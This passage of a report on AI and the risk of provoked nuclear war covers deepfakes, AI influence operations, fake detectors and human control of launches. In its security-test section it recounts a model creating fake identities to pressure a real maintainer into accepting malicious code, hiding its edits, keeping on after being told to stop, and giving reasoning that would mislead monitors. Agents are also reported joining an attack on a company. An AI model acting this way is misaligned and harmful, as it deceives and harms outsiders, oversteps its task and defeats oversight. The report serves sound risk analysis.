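None of these tests lets people call the speaker or look for the original footage, as they would in a real case. That is how people exposed the altered video of Pakistan's military spokesman in 2025. The experiments are good evidence that officials shouldn't trust their eyes and ears, but much weaker evidence about whether a fake would still be believed after a day of checking.

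### Fake accounts in a security test

The most relevant AI behaviour so far occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the conditions differed from those of public use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions.

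In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first security alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

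Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It did so as a by-product of trying to complete its assigned task. A configuration mistake had made the task look impossible in some runs, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Deceiving a government would be a much larger undertaking. Here the model faced one maintainer deciding about a piece of code, and the maintainer still refused.

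In October AISI (2026) published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools. Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and gave poor reasons for thinking so. The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 in place, the model usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack every time it went back to the task. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

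The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It makes the model harder to supervise, because anyone reading its reasoning would see a plausible claim that nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason. A developer's records may therefore be less useful than hoped for catching an AI plotter. For example, a model that fabricated a border incident might write in its notes that it was taking part in a war game.

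The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models had lower rates, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved better because of it. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated.

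Anthropic at first said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safely testing such systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AI agents have also acted together in large numbers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board during a security test in which they should have been isolated from one another. According to the report, about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

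### Influence operations with few readers

People have used AI for covert influence operations since at least 2023, mostly to write posts and articles under false names. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five such operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, had used its models. It rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. The top category includes operations that provoke a policy response, so the 2017 Qatar hack, which used no AI, would have qualified.

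In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts for the accounts and decided when each one should comment on or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the accounts' posts went viral. The two covert networks active in South Asia in 2025 did no better.

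Developers know only about the operations they catch, and they can't see how people use models that run on private computers. Outside research is slightly more worrying. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked website before and after it began using AI to write articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

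Small audiences make mass persuasion less of a worry, but a catalyst needs to reach only one influential official. AWD News also had a small audience, but its invented threat reached Pakistan's defence minister. Measured by views and shares, that story would have looked like a failure until the minister tweeted about it. A better measure would be how often false material gets into official briefings, but governments don't publish that.

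### AI that helps people check

Software can recognise some fakes better than people can. The detector that Müller and Choong used classified 94.5% of the recordings correctly, but only 83.7% of fakes from one of the newer kinds of speech model. The nine video detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did much worse. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored between 76 and 94 on an older set of videos but between 44 and 70 on a new one. All nine had learned from an older collection of fakes, so retraining would probably help until the next generation of video models appeared.

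Even a good detector would raise many false alarms in an intelligence agency. Suppose one recording in a thousand is fake and the detector is right 94.5% of the time about both real and fake recordings. The chance that a recording it flags is actually fake is

(0.001 × 0.945) / (0.001 × 0.945 + 0.999 × 0.055) ≈ 1.7%.

Analysts would still have to check the other 98% some other way, or learn to ignore the detector. The detector is more useful for checking a single recording that already looks suspicious.

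AI is probably more helpful with satellite images. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Analysts who used the software's results took 42 minutes on average, compared with about 60 hours for a traditional search, and were about as accurate. A government with its own satellites could use similar software against Johnson's plot to fake the movement of mobile missile launchers. It would have to be careful with images from anyone else, because AI can also generate convincing satellite images.

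AI can also speed up attribution, though so far the best examples come from investigators who already had the culprit's records. AISI used automated scanning alongside human experts to review its 122 runs in hours and days. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A government that received a forged message would have no such transcripts. After a nuclear explosion, AI might help compare debris with records of known material, but somebody would still have to collect the samples and separate them chemically.

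AI in early warning systems could lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a Chatham House article, argues that AI could recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people, giving leaders more time. It could also report an attack that isn't happening, and there are few real nuclear crises to train it on. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time for a response. Both could be true in the same crisis, if each side's faster analysis leads the other to expect a faster attack. Perhaps the safest use is to have AI look for reasons to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, though a system that found such reasons too easily could lead commanders to dismiss a real attack.

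### Keeping people in charge of launches

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, having each state make its own statement. Most of them have now made one.

These promises would stop a catalyst from exploiting an automated launch system. But governments can't easily inspect the software in each other's command systems, so the promises rest largely on trust. They also don't cover the software that prepares the information a leader sees. Messmer points out that American Patriot air-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were involved. Requiring a human to make the decision does little to stop a catalyst that is trying to deceive that human.

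### Which steps the evidence reaches

The evidence on provocation, the first step, is now quite strong. AI models can produce the false material, and at least one has used invented people against a real person without being told to.

The evidence on blame, the second step, is partial. The experiments asked people whether a recording was fake, not which country was responsible for an attack. Mythos 5 used false identities to hide that an AI was behind them, but it did not try to make anyone blame an innocent party. A model that can hide its role this way can presumably also try to frame someone else, but it may not be able to convince two governments.

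There is almost no evidence on retaliation or nuclear use, because the war games with language models did not include an outsider trying to provoke either side.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows why this gap matters. It gave each attempt a 0.12% chance of leading to nuclear war. If AI raised the chance that false blame sticks from 20% to 100% and changed nothing else, the total would be

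0.12% × (100 / 20) = 0.6%.

So even perfect deception would multiply the risk from a single attempt by only five. Better fakes could also raise the chance of retaliation if they made leaders more certain. A system running hundreds of agents at once could make far more attempts than the 2008 impostor, at least until someone noticed.

Researchers could study the missing steps safely by adapting the war game that Schneider and colleagues designed. In the adapted version, an AI outsider would feed false evidence to both sides, and the teams could telephone each other. This would show how often experienced officials blame the wrong state and what they do about it. It could also show whether the telephone still helps once the players know that the voice on it might be fake.
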